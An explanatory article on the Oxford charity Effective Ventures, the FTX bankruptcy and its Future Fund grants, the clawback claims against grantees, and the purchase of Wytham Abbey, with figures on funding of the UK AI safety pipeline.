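# The FTX collapse, Wytham Abbey and the Charity Commission inquiry into Effective Ventures

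## The charity, its funders and the route into AI safety

Effective Ventures (EV) is the shared name of two charities, one English and one American, that housed many of the central organisations of the effective altruism movement. The English charity, based in Oxford, faced three problems between 2022 and 2024. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose foundation was one of its donors, went bankrupt. Journalists and many of the movement's own members criticised the charity for buying Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a formal investigation. Another funder, Open Philanthropy, paid for the house, and the Commission acted because of the FTX bankruptcy, though people often say that FTX's money bought the house and that the purchase led to the investigation.

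The troubles mattered beyond one charity because EV ran or paid for much of the route into AI safety work in Britain. People in this field use technical research and policy work to try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Its members often compare charities by lives saved per pound, and look for large problems that too few people are working on.

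Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future should be a leading moral priority. If humanity survives, most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born, so a disaster that ended humanity would mean the loss of all those future lives as well as the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

Longtermism and EA together led many people towards AI. Longtermism gave them a reason to worry about it, since a badly controlled AI more capable than its makers is one of the few things that could plausibly end or permanently damage civilisation. They had also learned from EA to ask where one more person would make the most difference, and in the 2010s hardly anyone worked on the problem. The argument's weakness is that nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, or the effect of early work on it, in the way that a trial can measure the effect of malaria nets. The essay *Why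 Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?* noted that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours listed AI among its highest-priority problems.

### One charity and a name used twice

In 2011 two new Oxford groups needed a legal entity. Giving What We Can asked people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, named after the approximate length of a working life, advised people on careers that do good. Their members set up an umbrella body called the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the company was formed on 23 February 2012 and registered as a charity on 20 November that year. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, recalled in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (2022) that in its early days a dozen people worked in the basement of an estate agent's office, on starting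 salaries of £15,000, after he had lent the charity his life savings of £7,000.

Over the following years, the umbrella body also began its own work, running conferences and an online forum and supporting local groups. The staff who did this work also called themselves the Centre for Effective Altruism, so "CEA" came to mean both the whole charity and one project inside it. The charity resolved this ambiguity on 17 August 2022 by changing its legal name to Effective Ventures Foundation, and it added "(UK)" the following February. Here, "EV UK" means the English charity at every date, and "CEA" means only the project.

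Older documents still confuse readers because "CEA" can mean either the charity or the project that runs the conferences. The charity bought Wytham Abbey, and it was still called CEA when it completed the purchase in April 2022.

The American charity, formerly Centre for Effective Altruism USA and now EV US, is a separate legal body. Effective Ventures' *EV's Structure and Charitable Status* describes "Effective Ventures" as an umbrella term for the two charities. From July 2021 until December 2022, however, EV UK controlled EV US as its sole member, and many projects belonged to both.

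That arrangement distorts the best-known figure about EV's size. The register data reproduced in Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* show income rising from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million in the next. But Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) combined both charities for the first time, and treated EV US's existing net assets of £27.8 million as a donation. EV UK's own income was £55.7 million, of which £17 million was for the Abbey. Without the Abbey money, its income was about £38.7 million, roughly double the year before. That is very fast growth for a charity, but far less than the sevenfold rise in the register data.

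By mid-2022 the two charities housed about a dozen projects. CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were the best known. EA Funds made grants to small and early-stage projects. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, joined after leaving the University of Oxford in November 2021. Longview Philanthropy advised wealthy donors, the Forethought Foundation supported research on how to do the most good, and two smaller projects worked with teenagers.

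Most of EV UK's money came from individual donors and from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the main funder of EA and AI safety organisations. Open Philanthropy directs the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The 2022 accounts also record £1.48 million from FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, a new donor with enormous promised wealth. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) still listed dependence on Open Philanthropy for most of its funding as a key risk.

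### How fiscal sponsorship works

EV UK was the fiscal sponsor of its projects, which means that it held the money, staff contracts and legal liability for projects that had no legal identity of their own. For example, Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (EVF, June 2023)* lists CEA as the organisation supported by an $11 million award. The text below specifies that the grant goes to the Effective Ventures Foundation, because CEA is a project and cannot own a bank account or sign a contract.

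The sponsor records this money as a restricted fund, which the trustees may spend only on the purpose the donor chose. The fund for 80,000 Hours, for example, held £4.3 million at the start of the 2021–22 financial year, received £5.7 million, spent £3.4 million and ended the year with £6.6 million. The project's director decides how to use the money, while the sponsor employs the staff, runs the payroll, arranges visas, rents the offices and answers to the regulator.

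This arrangement suits a new project very well, because it can start work in weeks without recruiting trustees or a finance team. The drawback is that the projects share risk. A restriction controls how trustees spend money, but the project is still not a legal person, so anyone with a claim arising from it brings the claim against the charity. Money tied to a particular purpose has some protection in law, but the general reserves that back every project's payroll have much less. The projects also share one board, so an inquiry into its conduct concerns the body responsible for all of them, including those that never dealt with the donor in question.

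EA's own members disagreed about how far this made EV a single organisation. Some argued that project leaders had nearly the independence of a chief executive, and that it made no sense to think worse of 80,000 Hours because of a house it had no part in buying. Others replied that one board could hire and fire those leaders, so the same five people were ultimately accountable for every project. Both descriptions were accurate, because the projects ran independently from day to day but the board answered for all of them when a creditor or regulator wrote to the charity.

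### From a student group to a first job

The British AI safety pipeline was a series of steps that many people took in roughly the same order. Nobody designed it as a whole, and it had no formal entry requirements. Open Philanthropy said its EA funding was meant to support organisations that introduce people to the ideas, guide them and connect them with each other, which describes the pipeline fairly well.

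A mathematics student at a British university in early 2022 would probably have met EA through a student group, at a talk or a free dinner. In the year to June 2022, CEA funded or advised more than 40 university, city and national groups and made over 160 small grants for expenses such as books and events. The group might then have offered her an introductory course, usually several weeks of set readings with a small discussion group. Volunteers and local organisations ran many of these courses. The Cambridge group had a course specifically on AI safety, and its parent company, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, received £914,000 in grants through EV that year. People from that team later founded BlueDot Impact, which provides AI safety courses. Idealist's *Effective Ventures*, a later listing, includes BlueDot among EV's projects.

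The next step was conferences and retreats, where students could meet people already doing the work. CEA ran the main series itself. In the year to June 2022, its EA Global conferences drew 2,843 people, its regional EAGx conferences 2,055, and smaller retreats and events 254. EV UK bought Wytham Abbey to add a permanent venue for more specialised gatherings.

She could apply to 80,000 Hours for one-to-one advice or use its job board. Its advisers held over 1,000 calls that year, with a core staff that grew from 12 to 17. If she wanted six months to study machine learning or try a research idea, she could ask for a small grant, and EA Funds was one of the obvious places to ask. Together, the two EV charities made grants to 826 individuals worth £11.9 million, an average of about £14,400 each. Those grants covered every cause that EA supports, from animal welfare to pandemics, and the accounts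 do not show how many went to AI safety.

EV played a smaller part in the last step, getting a first job. GovAI, which was part of EV, was hiring its first group of early-career fellows and planning one-year posts for new researchers. Most other jobs were outside EV, at Google's DeepMind in London, in university institutes, or at young companies such as London's Conjecture, which received £186,000 in grants through EV.

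EV was thus strongest at the beginning and middle of the route. It ran the big conferences and the best-known advice service, and it helped to pay for student groups, courses and people's first independent work. EV published these counts only as worldwide totals, so they indicate the size of its programmes but not how many British people took part. Some researchers came to AI safety from a doctorate in machine learning and never had much to do with EA.

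### Why funders thought they had money to spare

In 2021 and early 2022 the people who ran these organisations believed they were short of talent. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, explained the reasoning in the organisation's *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021). He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, including $22.5 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna and $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX. The total had grown by some 37 per cent a year since 2015, but the movement had only about 7,400 active members and was giving away around $420 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of the committed money.

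Todd illustrated the gap with deliberately simple numbers. Suppose there are 7,500 people, EA donors need to employ 30 per cent of them, and each costs $100,000 a year. The annual wage bill is $225 million. Spending only 2 per cent of a $50 billion fund each year would provide $1 billion, leaving $775 million a year with no one to spend it on. Todd called this a "funding overhang". The same calculation for 2015, with $10 billion and 2,500 people, gives an overhang of $125 million.

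MacAskill took the argument further in May 2022. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, then had an estimated fortune of $24 billion and said he would give nearly all of it away. FTX's new grant-making fund, the Future Fund, aimed to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. MacAskill calculated that even $300 million would be $1.2 billion less than the annual return on the wealth of Bankman-Fried and his colleague Gary Wang. He thought AI risk was one of the hardest fields to spend the money in, because few organisations could absorb it. He concluded that frugality now mattered less than it had in the basement, and that saving time and building projects that could grow mattered more.

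Much of this wealth existed only on paper. The FTX founders held most of the company's shares, and Todd pointed out that trying to sell a large part of them would probably crash the price. He also warned that FTX's value could easily drop by 80 per cent. MacAskill wrote that total funding could "decrease by a lot, especially if FTX crashes". Both men still advised the movement to prepare for abundant funding.

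Grants were hard to get even though funders had plenty of money. MacAskill reported that the Future Fund had turned down more than 95 per cent of the applications to its open call. Funders applied a funding bar, the minimum expected good per pound that they required before making a grant. They had more money than the projects above that bar could use, and they preferred to keep the remainder for better projects later.

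In global health, funders can express the bar for funding as a number. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, set its bar as a multiple of the good done by giving cash to poor households, and at the time was considering lowering it from eight times to five. AI safety has no such unit. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, described the substitute in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). Staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months from best to worst and sorted them into tiers. They separately worked out what they could afford to spend each year if the money had to last for 20 to 50 years. With investment returns of 5 per cent, spending about 8 per cent of the starting capital each year uses up the money in 20 years, and spending 5.5 per cent uses it up in 50. They then moved down the ranking and drew the line where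 the total cost of the grants above it reached a sustainable sum. By Karnofsky's own account, the process was messy and relied heavily on intuition.

A bar set this way depends on the funder's budget and the competing proposals as well as on the project itself. Suppose a funder has £4 million and receives five proposals costing £1 million each. It funds the top four. If its budget falls to £2 million, the third and fourth are rejected, although nothing about them has changed. They are also rejected if the budget stays at £4 million but two stronger applicants apply because their previous funder has gone bankrupt.

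### Timeline, November 2021 to January 2026

| Date | Episode | Event |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Wytham Abbey | Open Philanthropy funds the purchase of the house |
| February 2022 | FTX | The FTX Foundation launches the Future Fund |
| 1 April 2022 | Wytham Abbey | EV UK, then still named the Centre for Effective Altruism, completes the purchase |
| 17 August 2022 | EV | The charity changes its name to Effective Ventures Foundation |
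| 11 November 2022 | FTX | FTX and its affiliates file for bankruptcy |
| 19 November 2022 | Inquiry | EV UK reports the collapse to the Charity Commission as a serious incident |
| 19 December 2022 | Inquiry | The Commission opens a statutory inquiry, its most formal kind of investigation |
| November 2023 | EV | The trustees of EV UK decide to turn every project into an independent body |
| Late 2023 | FTX | Both EV charities agree settlements with the FTX bankruptcy estate |
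| 22 May 2024 | Inquiry | The Commission publishes its report and closes the inquiry |
| Summer 2024 | Wytham Abbey | EV UK markets the house at the price it paid |
| November 2024 to April 2025 | EV | GovAI, Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Non-Trivial, a programme for teenagers, leave in turn |
| November 2025 | Wytham Abbey | EV UK sells the house for £6 million |
| January 2026 | EV | The trustees sign accounts that expect the charity to wind down "in 2026 or beyond" |

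## The collapse of FTX and of its Future Fund

Todd and MacAskill had warned that FTX, like any young company in a volatile market, might lose most of its value. FTX instead failed because Bankman-Fried had let his own trading firm take customers' deposits, and when customers asked for their money in November 2022, FTX could not pay them. The Future Fund, which depended on his fortune, ended the same week.

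### How the deposits reached Alameda

FTX ran a cryptocurrency exchange and earned a fee on each trade. Customers kept dollars and coins in FTX accounts, and Bankman-Fried assured them that FTX held these deposits safely. An exchange that leaves deposits untouched can repay all its customers at once, whereas a bank cannot, because it lends out most of its deposits.

Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm he had started in 2017, two years before FTX. Alameda traded with its own money and with loans. In FTX's early days the exchange had no bank account of its own, so customers wired their dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled. Alameda kept this money, while FTX added the amount of each deposit to the customer's balance on the exchange.

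Alameda also traded on FTX, with privileges that no other customer had. FTX's software automatically sold an ordinary trader's holdings if their losses came close to the value of their collateral. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and wrote much of its code, testified that Bankman-Fried had told him to exempt Alameda. Alameda could run a negative balance, up to a limit that eventually reached $65 billion. Any money it withdrew beyond its own balance came from other customers' deposits.

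Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply in the spring of 2022, and Alameda's lenders asked for their loans back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, told the jury that it repaid them with FTX customers' money. She said Alameda took about $14 billion from customers in all and could return only part of it.

### The run and the bankruptcy

On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which listed assets of $14.6 billion. About $5.8 billion of that was FTT, a token that FTX had created. FTT gave its holders discounts on FTX's fees, so it was worth something only while people trusted FTX. If FTX got into trouble, Alameda's largest asset would lose its value just when FTX needed Alameda to repay.

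Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT. The price fell, and customers withdrew about $6 billion in three days. FTX stopped paying withdrawals on 8 November. Binance agreed that day to buy the company and backed out the next day. On 11 November FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive.

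The trial judge later put customers' losses at about $8 billion, investors' at $1.7 billion and lenders' at $1.3 billion, according to *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026). Customers eventually did better than those figures suggest, because cryptocurrency prices recovered and the estate sold FTX's investments. The bankruptcy court approved a plan in October 2024 that promised most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the filing. They did not get their coins back, however, and many of those coins were by then worth far more than they had been that day.

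### Conviction, appeal and request for a pardon

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, after Wang, Ellison and another colleague, Nishad Singh, had pleaded guilty and testified against him. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

On appeal, Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that the trial judge should have let him show that his investments were sound and that everyone would eventually have got their money back. The appeals court rejected this on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the fraud was complete as soon as he moved customers' money to Alameda, however strongly he believed that he could return it. According to Neumeister, the judges wrote that he had been "using FTX as his own personal piggy bank". ABI's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026) records that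 they also upheld an order to forfeit $11 billion.

Bankman-Fried has sought relief elsewhere, so far without success. The trial judge had already refused him a new trial in April (White, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*). In June he asked President Trump for a pardon (The Straits Times, 2026, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*). In September he petitioned the Supreme Court, and the government had until 16 November to respond (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*). He was still in prison on 30 November 2026 (Toon, 2026, *More than a quarter of Forbes' 'Hall of Shame' are crypto figures*).

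### How the Future Fund gave money away

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, led the Future Fund. His small team included MacAskill and Leopold Aschenbrenner, later known for his writing on AI. They wanted to find out how a few people could give away very large sums quickly, and they tried three methods at once. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes these methods in detail.

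The Future Fund's staff preferred regranting to their other ways of making grants. The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars each and let them choose whom to support. Staff checked each choice for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the effective altruism community, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good their grants seemed. It set aside more than $100 million for a trial of about six months, but by June more than half of the regrantors had made no grants.

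Regrantors, spread across many networks, were meant to notice talent that a central office would miss. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley who had an offer from a law firm. The fund approved $175,000 for him within a day, in time for him to turn the firm down and work on biosecurity. The method's weakness was that regrantors naturally gave to people they knew or had heard of. The fund estimated that it would have made about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, even without giving the regrantors much benefit of the doubt.

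Anyone could apply to the open call during three weeks in the spring of 2022. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69. First reviewers scored about a fifth of the applications at least six out of ten, and the fund accepted 18 per cent of those, or roughly 60. An application that scored lower therefore had almost no chance. The team had hoped to attract founders from outside the movement, but most of the promising proposals came from people already in EA or already working on the same problems.

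Staff also chose 25 much larger grants and investments themselves. These included $15 million for Longview Philanthropy, one of EV's projects, to distribute, and $5 million for the Atlas Fellowship, which offered teenagers scholarships and a summer programme.

By mid-June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. In the table, the staff-led figures for AI and effective altruism are the totals minus the amounts given through the other two methods, so they may be off by about $1 million because of rounding.

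| Method | All grants and investments | Artificial intelligence | Effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 ($31m) | 60 ($11m) | 41 ($7m) |
| Open call | 69 ($26m to $27m) | 15 ($5m) | 10 ($3m) |
| Staff-led | 25 ($73m) | 1 ($4m) | 10 ($24m) |
| Total | 262 ($132m) | 76 ($20m) | 61 ($34m) |

AI received 15 per cent of the money, less than biological risks, which received $30 million. But AI had more grants than any other field, and nearly four-fifths of them came through regranting, the method that was best at finding people whom no other funder knew. Beckstead and colleagues expected other funders to pay for most of the best staff-led projects if the Future Fund did not, but thought that they themselves would not otherwise have heard of most of the regrants. If they were right, the fund's small AI grants were among its hardest to replace.

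### Small grants to people starting out

Some of the regrants paid individuals to enter a new field. The fund had made more than 30 grants to develop talent or help people change careers, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. Thomas Kwa, for example, received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for a salary and computing time to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mainly in AI safety.

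Twenty of these student grants would cost $60,000 at the bottom of that range and $400,000 at the top. Across all fields, the fund made 119 grants of less than $50,000. These were 45 per cent of its grants by number but cost about $2 million in total, or 1.5 per cent of the money. The 41 grants and investments of at least $500,000 came to $109 million. Another donor could have replaced all the small grants for less than half the price of the Atlas Fellowship, if someone had been willing to find and assess more than a hundred people.

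The fund also paid for courses. The ML Safety Scholars Program received up to $490,000 to teach machine learning and AI safety to as many as 100 students over nine weeks, or about $4,900 a place. Non-Trivial, EV's programme for teenagers, won $1 million through the open call to help students plan careers working on the world's most pressing problems.

### Money paid, promised and expected

Accounts of how much FTX gave to these causes use several very different figures. The largest is the up to $1 billion that the Future Fund hoped, but had not committed, to spend in 2022. By June the fund had made grants and investments worth $132 million. Recipients had received at most that much in cash by then, since grants can be paid in instalments. The fund expected to make another $25 million of grants soon but had not settled the details. By the start of September its published total was about $160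 million.

Some people had made plans around money that the Future Fund had advertised but not awarded. In September 2022 it announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for essays that changed the fund's views on the risks of advanced AI. Entrants were still writing when FTX went bankrupt, and they had no grant agreement to enforce.

FTX's investment in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, causes more confusion than any of these. In April 2022 FTX and Alameda put $500 million into the company, 25 times as much as the Future Fund had given to AI by June. The New York Times counted more than $530 million in AI grants and investments by Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, or about $30 million without Anthropic.

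The $500 million bought shares in Anthropic, which kept the cash after the bankruptcy. In 2024 FTX's estate sold the shares to other investors for about $1.3 billion. AI safety researchers elsewhere were never going to receive the $500 million, so it should not count as funding they lost.

### The team resigns

The Future Fund's team resigned as FTX was failing. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dated the announcement to Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report that dated it to 11 November. Time zones may explain the difference, since a statement published on Thursday evening in America appeared on Friday in Britain.

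In the statement, the team told grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. The team could no longer process payments, and wrote that it had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind the foundation (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised, gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in their personal capacities.

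Some grantees were waiting for money that would never come, including people in Britain who had already planned their year around it. Others had been paid but did not know whether they could keep the money. ABI noted that some researchers were trying to return their grants before anyone ordered them to.

### When a bankrupt donor can take its money back

A clawback is a demand by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money the company paid out before it failed. The law allows this even when the recipient did nothing wrong, because a failing company could otherwise pay favored creditors or give its assets away, leaving less for everyone else it owes.

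American bankruptcy law gave FTX's estate two main kinds of claim. One, a preference claim, covers payments to creditors in the 90 days before the filing, in this case from the middle of August 2022. It is meant to stop a company from paying some creditors in full just before it collapses. Lawyers disagreed about whether it applied to grants, since a gift does not usually settle a debt.

A fraudulent transfer claim can cover transfers made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, and some state laws allow longer. The estate can bring one if the company meant to keep money from its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. The second ground was the greater danger for grantees, because a grant for AI research brings the donor no money.

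Suppose FTX had agreed to pay a researcher $90,000 in three equal payments, in May 2022, September 2022 and January 2023. The September payment fell within the periods for both preference and fraudulent transfer claims. The May payment was too early for a preference claim, but the estate could still pursue it as a fraudulent transfer. The January payment never arrived. If the researcher had a binding agreement, she could claim that $30,000 from the estate as an unsecured creditor. Her landlord could keep the rent she had paid out of the grant, because he had provided a home in exchange and knew nothing of the fraud.

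The grants' different sources complicated matters. Some payments came from the FTX Foundation, which was not among the bankrupt companies, while others appear to have come directly from Alameda or a related company in bankruptcy. The law lets a bankruptcy estate follow money through an intermediary to a later recipient, but that recipient has a defence if they gave value for the money in good faith. Nobody knew whether a court would accept charitable work as value, because even good research did nothing to repay FTX's customers.

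Lawyers advised grantees to avoid decisions they could not reverse. The case would take years, and someone who returned money in the first week might be giving back money that nobody would have asked for. The lawyers told grantees to stop spending what was left if they could afford to, which was hard for anyone who needed the grant to pay next month's rent. They also told grantees to keep their records and to find their own lawyer if a formal demand arrived. Grantees could then offer a defence or negotiate a smaller repayment.

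EA's members also disagreed on the moral question. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, argued that people who had already done the work should not harm themselves by giving back their pay. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued instead that grantees should help the estate recover money for the people FTX had cheated. Its author later added a reader's warning, in capital letters, that nobody should follow such advice from non-lawyers.

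FTX's bankruptcy estate went after the largest donations first. According to *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team, a court-appointed examiner found in 2024 that FTX companies had made more than 1,200 charitable donations. The estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. Its lawyers thought that the smallest donations would cost more to pursue than they would bring in, but many people with grants below $50,000 had still received letters asking for the money back.

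The FTX estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy filing, according to *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired* (Molly, 2025). A letter demanding money did not extend it. Most American grantees whom the estate had not sued no longer had to worry about a lawsuit, but Molly warned that recipients abroad might still face claims under local laws with longer limits, such as New Zealand's six years.

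One case was still open in September 2026. In 2024, FTX had sued Manifold Markets, which runs a prediction market, over a Future Fund grant of about $500,000. Piancey (2026), in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*, reported that FTX's estate had since added Manifold's charitable offshoot, Manifund, to the suit and raised its demand to at least $1,508,000. The extra $1 million equals the investment in Manifold Markets that the Future Fund had listed in June 2022.

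Manifund also continued the practice of regranting. By its own count, it has given almost $20 million to nearly 500 projects. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) describes much of its work as directly inspired by the Future Fund.

### What EA leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried had fallen out with other members of the movement long before FTX failed. In April 2018 Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda with him, left with a group of colleagues. After the bankruptcy, she wrote that they had left partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics.

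Charlotte Alter reported in Time in March 2023 that people involved in the dispute had complained about Bankman-Fried to several EA leaders, including MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. They had told the leaders that he was untrustworthy, lied to colleagues and refused to adopt normal business practices. Some of Alter's sources felt that the leaders had dismissed these complaints as an ordinary quarrel at a start-up.

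MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer Time's detailed questions because an independent investigation commissioned by EV was still under way. Karnofsky did not answer the magazine's questions either. MacAskill spoke more freely in 2024 and maintained that he had known about the split at Alameda but had not suspected fraud.

The dates support part of that defence. FTX did not exist in 2018, so nobody could have warned the leaders then that Bankman-Fried was taking its customers' deposits. Founders often quarrel, and outsiders can rarely tell who is right. According to Michael Lewis's *Going Infinite* (2023), Alameda could not find about $4 million of cryptocurrency during the dispute. It turned up after the critics had left, which made Bankman-Fried look better to those who stayed. Professional investors with far more access to FTX's finances later trusted him too, and lost $1.7 billion.

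The complaints were about dishonesty and weak financial controls, which later made the fraud possible. The leaders could have acted on them without predicting a crime, by asking who audited FTX, whether its customers' money was separate from Alameda's, and how much of the movement's work should depend on one man whom several former colleagues did not trust. Instead, Beckstead and MacAskill went to work at Bankman-Fried's foundation, and MacAskill's public support helped to persuade others in the movement that they could rely on Bankman-Fried's money.

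## The purchase of Wytham Abbey

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy agreed to fund the purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford, as a venue for workshops and retreats. Donors to effective altruism believed at the time that they had more money than good projects, and the expectation of FTX's money influenced the purchase, although FTX did not pay for it. EV UK completed the purchase in April 2022 for about £14.9 million.

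### The house and the deal

Wytham Abbey stands in the village of Wytham, three miles north-west of the centre of Oxford. It dates from around 1480, when the land belonged to the abbots of Abingdon, and an earl remodelled it in the Gothic style in 1809–10. The University of Oxford later inherited the estate, divided the house into 14 flats and put it up for sale in 1991, when it was in poor repair. A couple restored it as a family home and later sold it to the charity with 25 acres of grounds. The house has about 27,000 square feet of floor space and is Grade I listed, the highest level of protection for a historic building in England, so an owner needs official consent for most alterations.

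Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give most of their money, records two grants totalling £17,324,697 for buying, renovating and running the house. That is about £2.4 million more than the purchase price.

The idea came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training and one of EV UK's trustees. He found the house, raised the money and asked his fellow trustees to act as fiscal sponsor. He and his wife also paid a small part of the cost to show they were willing to risk their own money. By his account, the board made two decisions, first to take on the project and then to buy the house with money the donor had given for that purpose. He argued that by the second decision it would have been "wild" to do anything else. He also thought the project would probably have found another legal home if EV UK had refused. The staff who ran conferences under the name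 CEA had no part in either decision.

### Why many people thought FTX had paid

EV denied that any FTX money went into the house. Shakeel Hashim, then CEA's head of communications, wrote in late 2022 that none of the money had come from FTX or from people and organisations connected with it. Claire Zabel, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for building the longtermist community, then said that Open Philanthropy was the main donor. The timing supports their accounts, since Open Philanthropy committed the money three months before the Future Fund launched.

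It was easy to assume, wrongly, that FTX had paid for Wytham Abbey. EV had taken other money from FTX's foundation, and two EV trustees, Beckstead and MacAskill, had worked at the Future Fund. EV UK completed the purchase while FTX's giving was at its height, and most people heard about it a few weeks after the bankruptcy. At first EV did not name the donor, and Open Philanthropy had not yet published the grant. FTX's foundation had paid for a different country house, a chateau at Hostačov in the Czech Republic, by giving 107 million crowns (nearly £4 million) to a Czech group that wanted it as an events venue.

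Headline writers later repeated the association, as in The Daily Beast's *Charity Boosted by Sam Bankman-Fried Tries to Offload $20M Mansion* and Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). Below the headline, however, Civil Society's reporter explained that the £17 million was not crypto money.

FTX influenced the purchase indirectly. Zabel said Open Philanthropy was looking for more ways to spend its own money partly because of the money available from the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy was less demanding because it believed Bankman-Fried would give plenty.

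### The funder's case

Zabel explained the grant in December 2022 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Her team judged grants by how many promising people each dollar would persuade to build careers around longtermist problems. In late 2021 the team had plenty of money but few staff to give it away, so it was experimenting with trusting other people's plans and approving projects by default if they were ready to start, served its main aims and did not cost an enormous amount.

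Her argument began with the value of meeting in person. Open Philanthropy had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work. Many said events had strongly influenced them, particularly those where newcomers met people who already worked full-time in a field.

Good venues for those events were scarce and filled up far in advance. Open Philanthropy supported projects that together ran dozens of events a year, many of them in Britain and around San Francisco, and the number was growing fast. Organisers sometimes discovered problems with a venue only after the guests had arrived, and had to move everyone mid-event. At each new venue, staff also had to learn the layout, find suppliers and carry equipment in and out.

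Renting a venue near one of the movement's main centres was also expensive. It often cost between $30,000 and $100,000 for a single event, although a short student event might cost only $10,000. Venues further away cost less, but busy professionals were less willing to travel to them.

Because EV UK could resell the house, Zabel's team estimated the real cost as "somewhere in the low millions", well below the purchase price. They would not have been surprised to lose some money overall, but thought they were unlikely to lose most of it. The estimated cost was low enough for them to approve the project by default.

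Cotton-Barratt cared more about how a dedicated place could help people think. The best workshops of his doctoral years had been at Oberwolfach, a mathematics centre that the German government funds, and he wanted something similar for people asking what mattered most in the world. He estimated that the house could cost anywhere from moderately less to slightly more than renting, depending on how much people used it, which he could not know in advance. He expected the main benefit to come from workshops that nobody would otherwise have held.

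Zabel also listed the doubts her team had before the purchase. Cotton-Barratt was driving the project but did not want to be the main person running the house afterwards. Refurbishment and upkeep might take much more time and money than he forecast. The deal might be moving too fast for anyone to investigate the building properly or see whether a better one came up. The team was also unsure whether he had worked out in enough detail which events would take place there, or how many of them the house would suit. Colleagues at Open Philanthropy argued over how much to give and on what terms. They told Cotton-Barratt that they would review the use of the house and discuss selling it if the results were poor.

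A buyer would normally settle most of these questions before spending £15 million. Zabel's team went ahead without the answers because it was deliberately lowering its barriers and the resale value seemed to limit what it could lose.

### What the survey could show

Open Philanthropy ran the survey between September and November 2020, according to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*. Staff and advisers invited 242 people, mostly people whose careers they already expected to do an unusual amount of good, and 217 replied. The questions took two or three hours to answer. Respondents described the events, people and ideas that had most increased the good they expected to do, and rated the influence of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups.

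This is a reasonable way to learn what successful people remember as important, but it cannot show how often events succeed. Suppose 100 respondents credited a retreat with changing their careers. That would be one in three attendees if 300 people had gone to such retreats, but one in 50 if 5,000 had. The survey results would be the same either way, because they leave out almost everyone who attended and then did something else. Rose acknowledged that the results were "primarily data about success stories" and included very little about people who had started towards longtermist work and turned away.

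Respondents also had to guess what they would have done otherwise. Someone already keen enough to spend a weekend discussing AI risk might have entered the field anyway, through a book or a friend.

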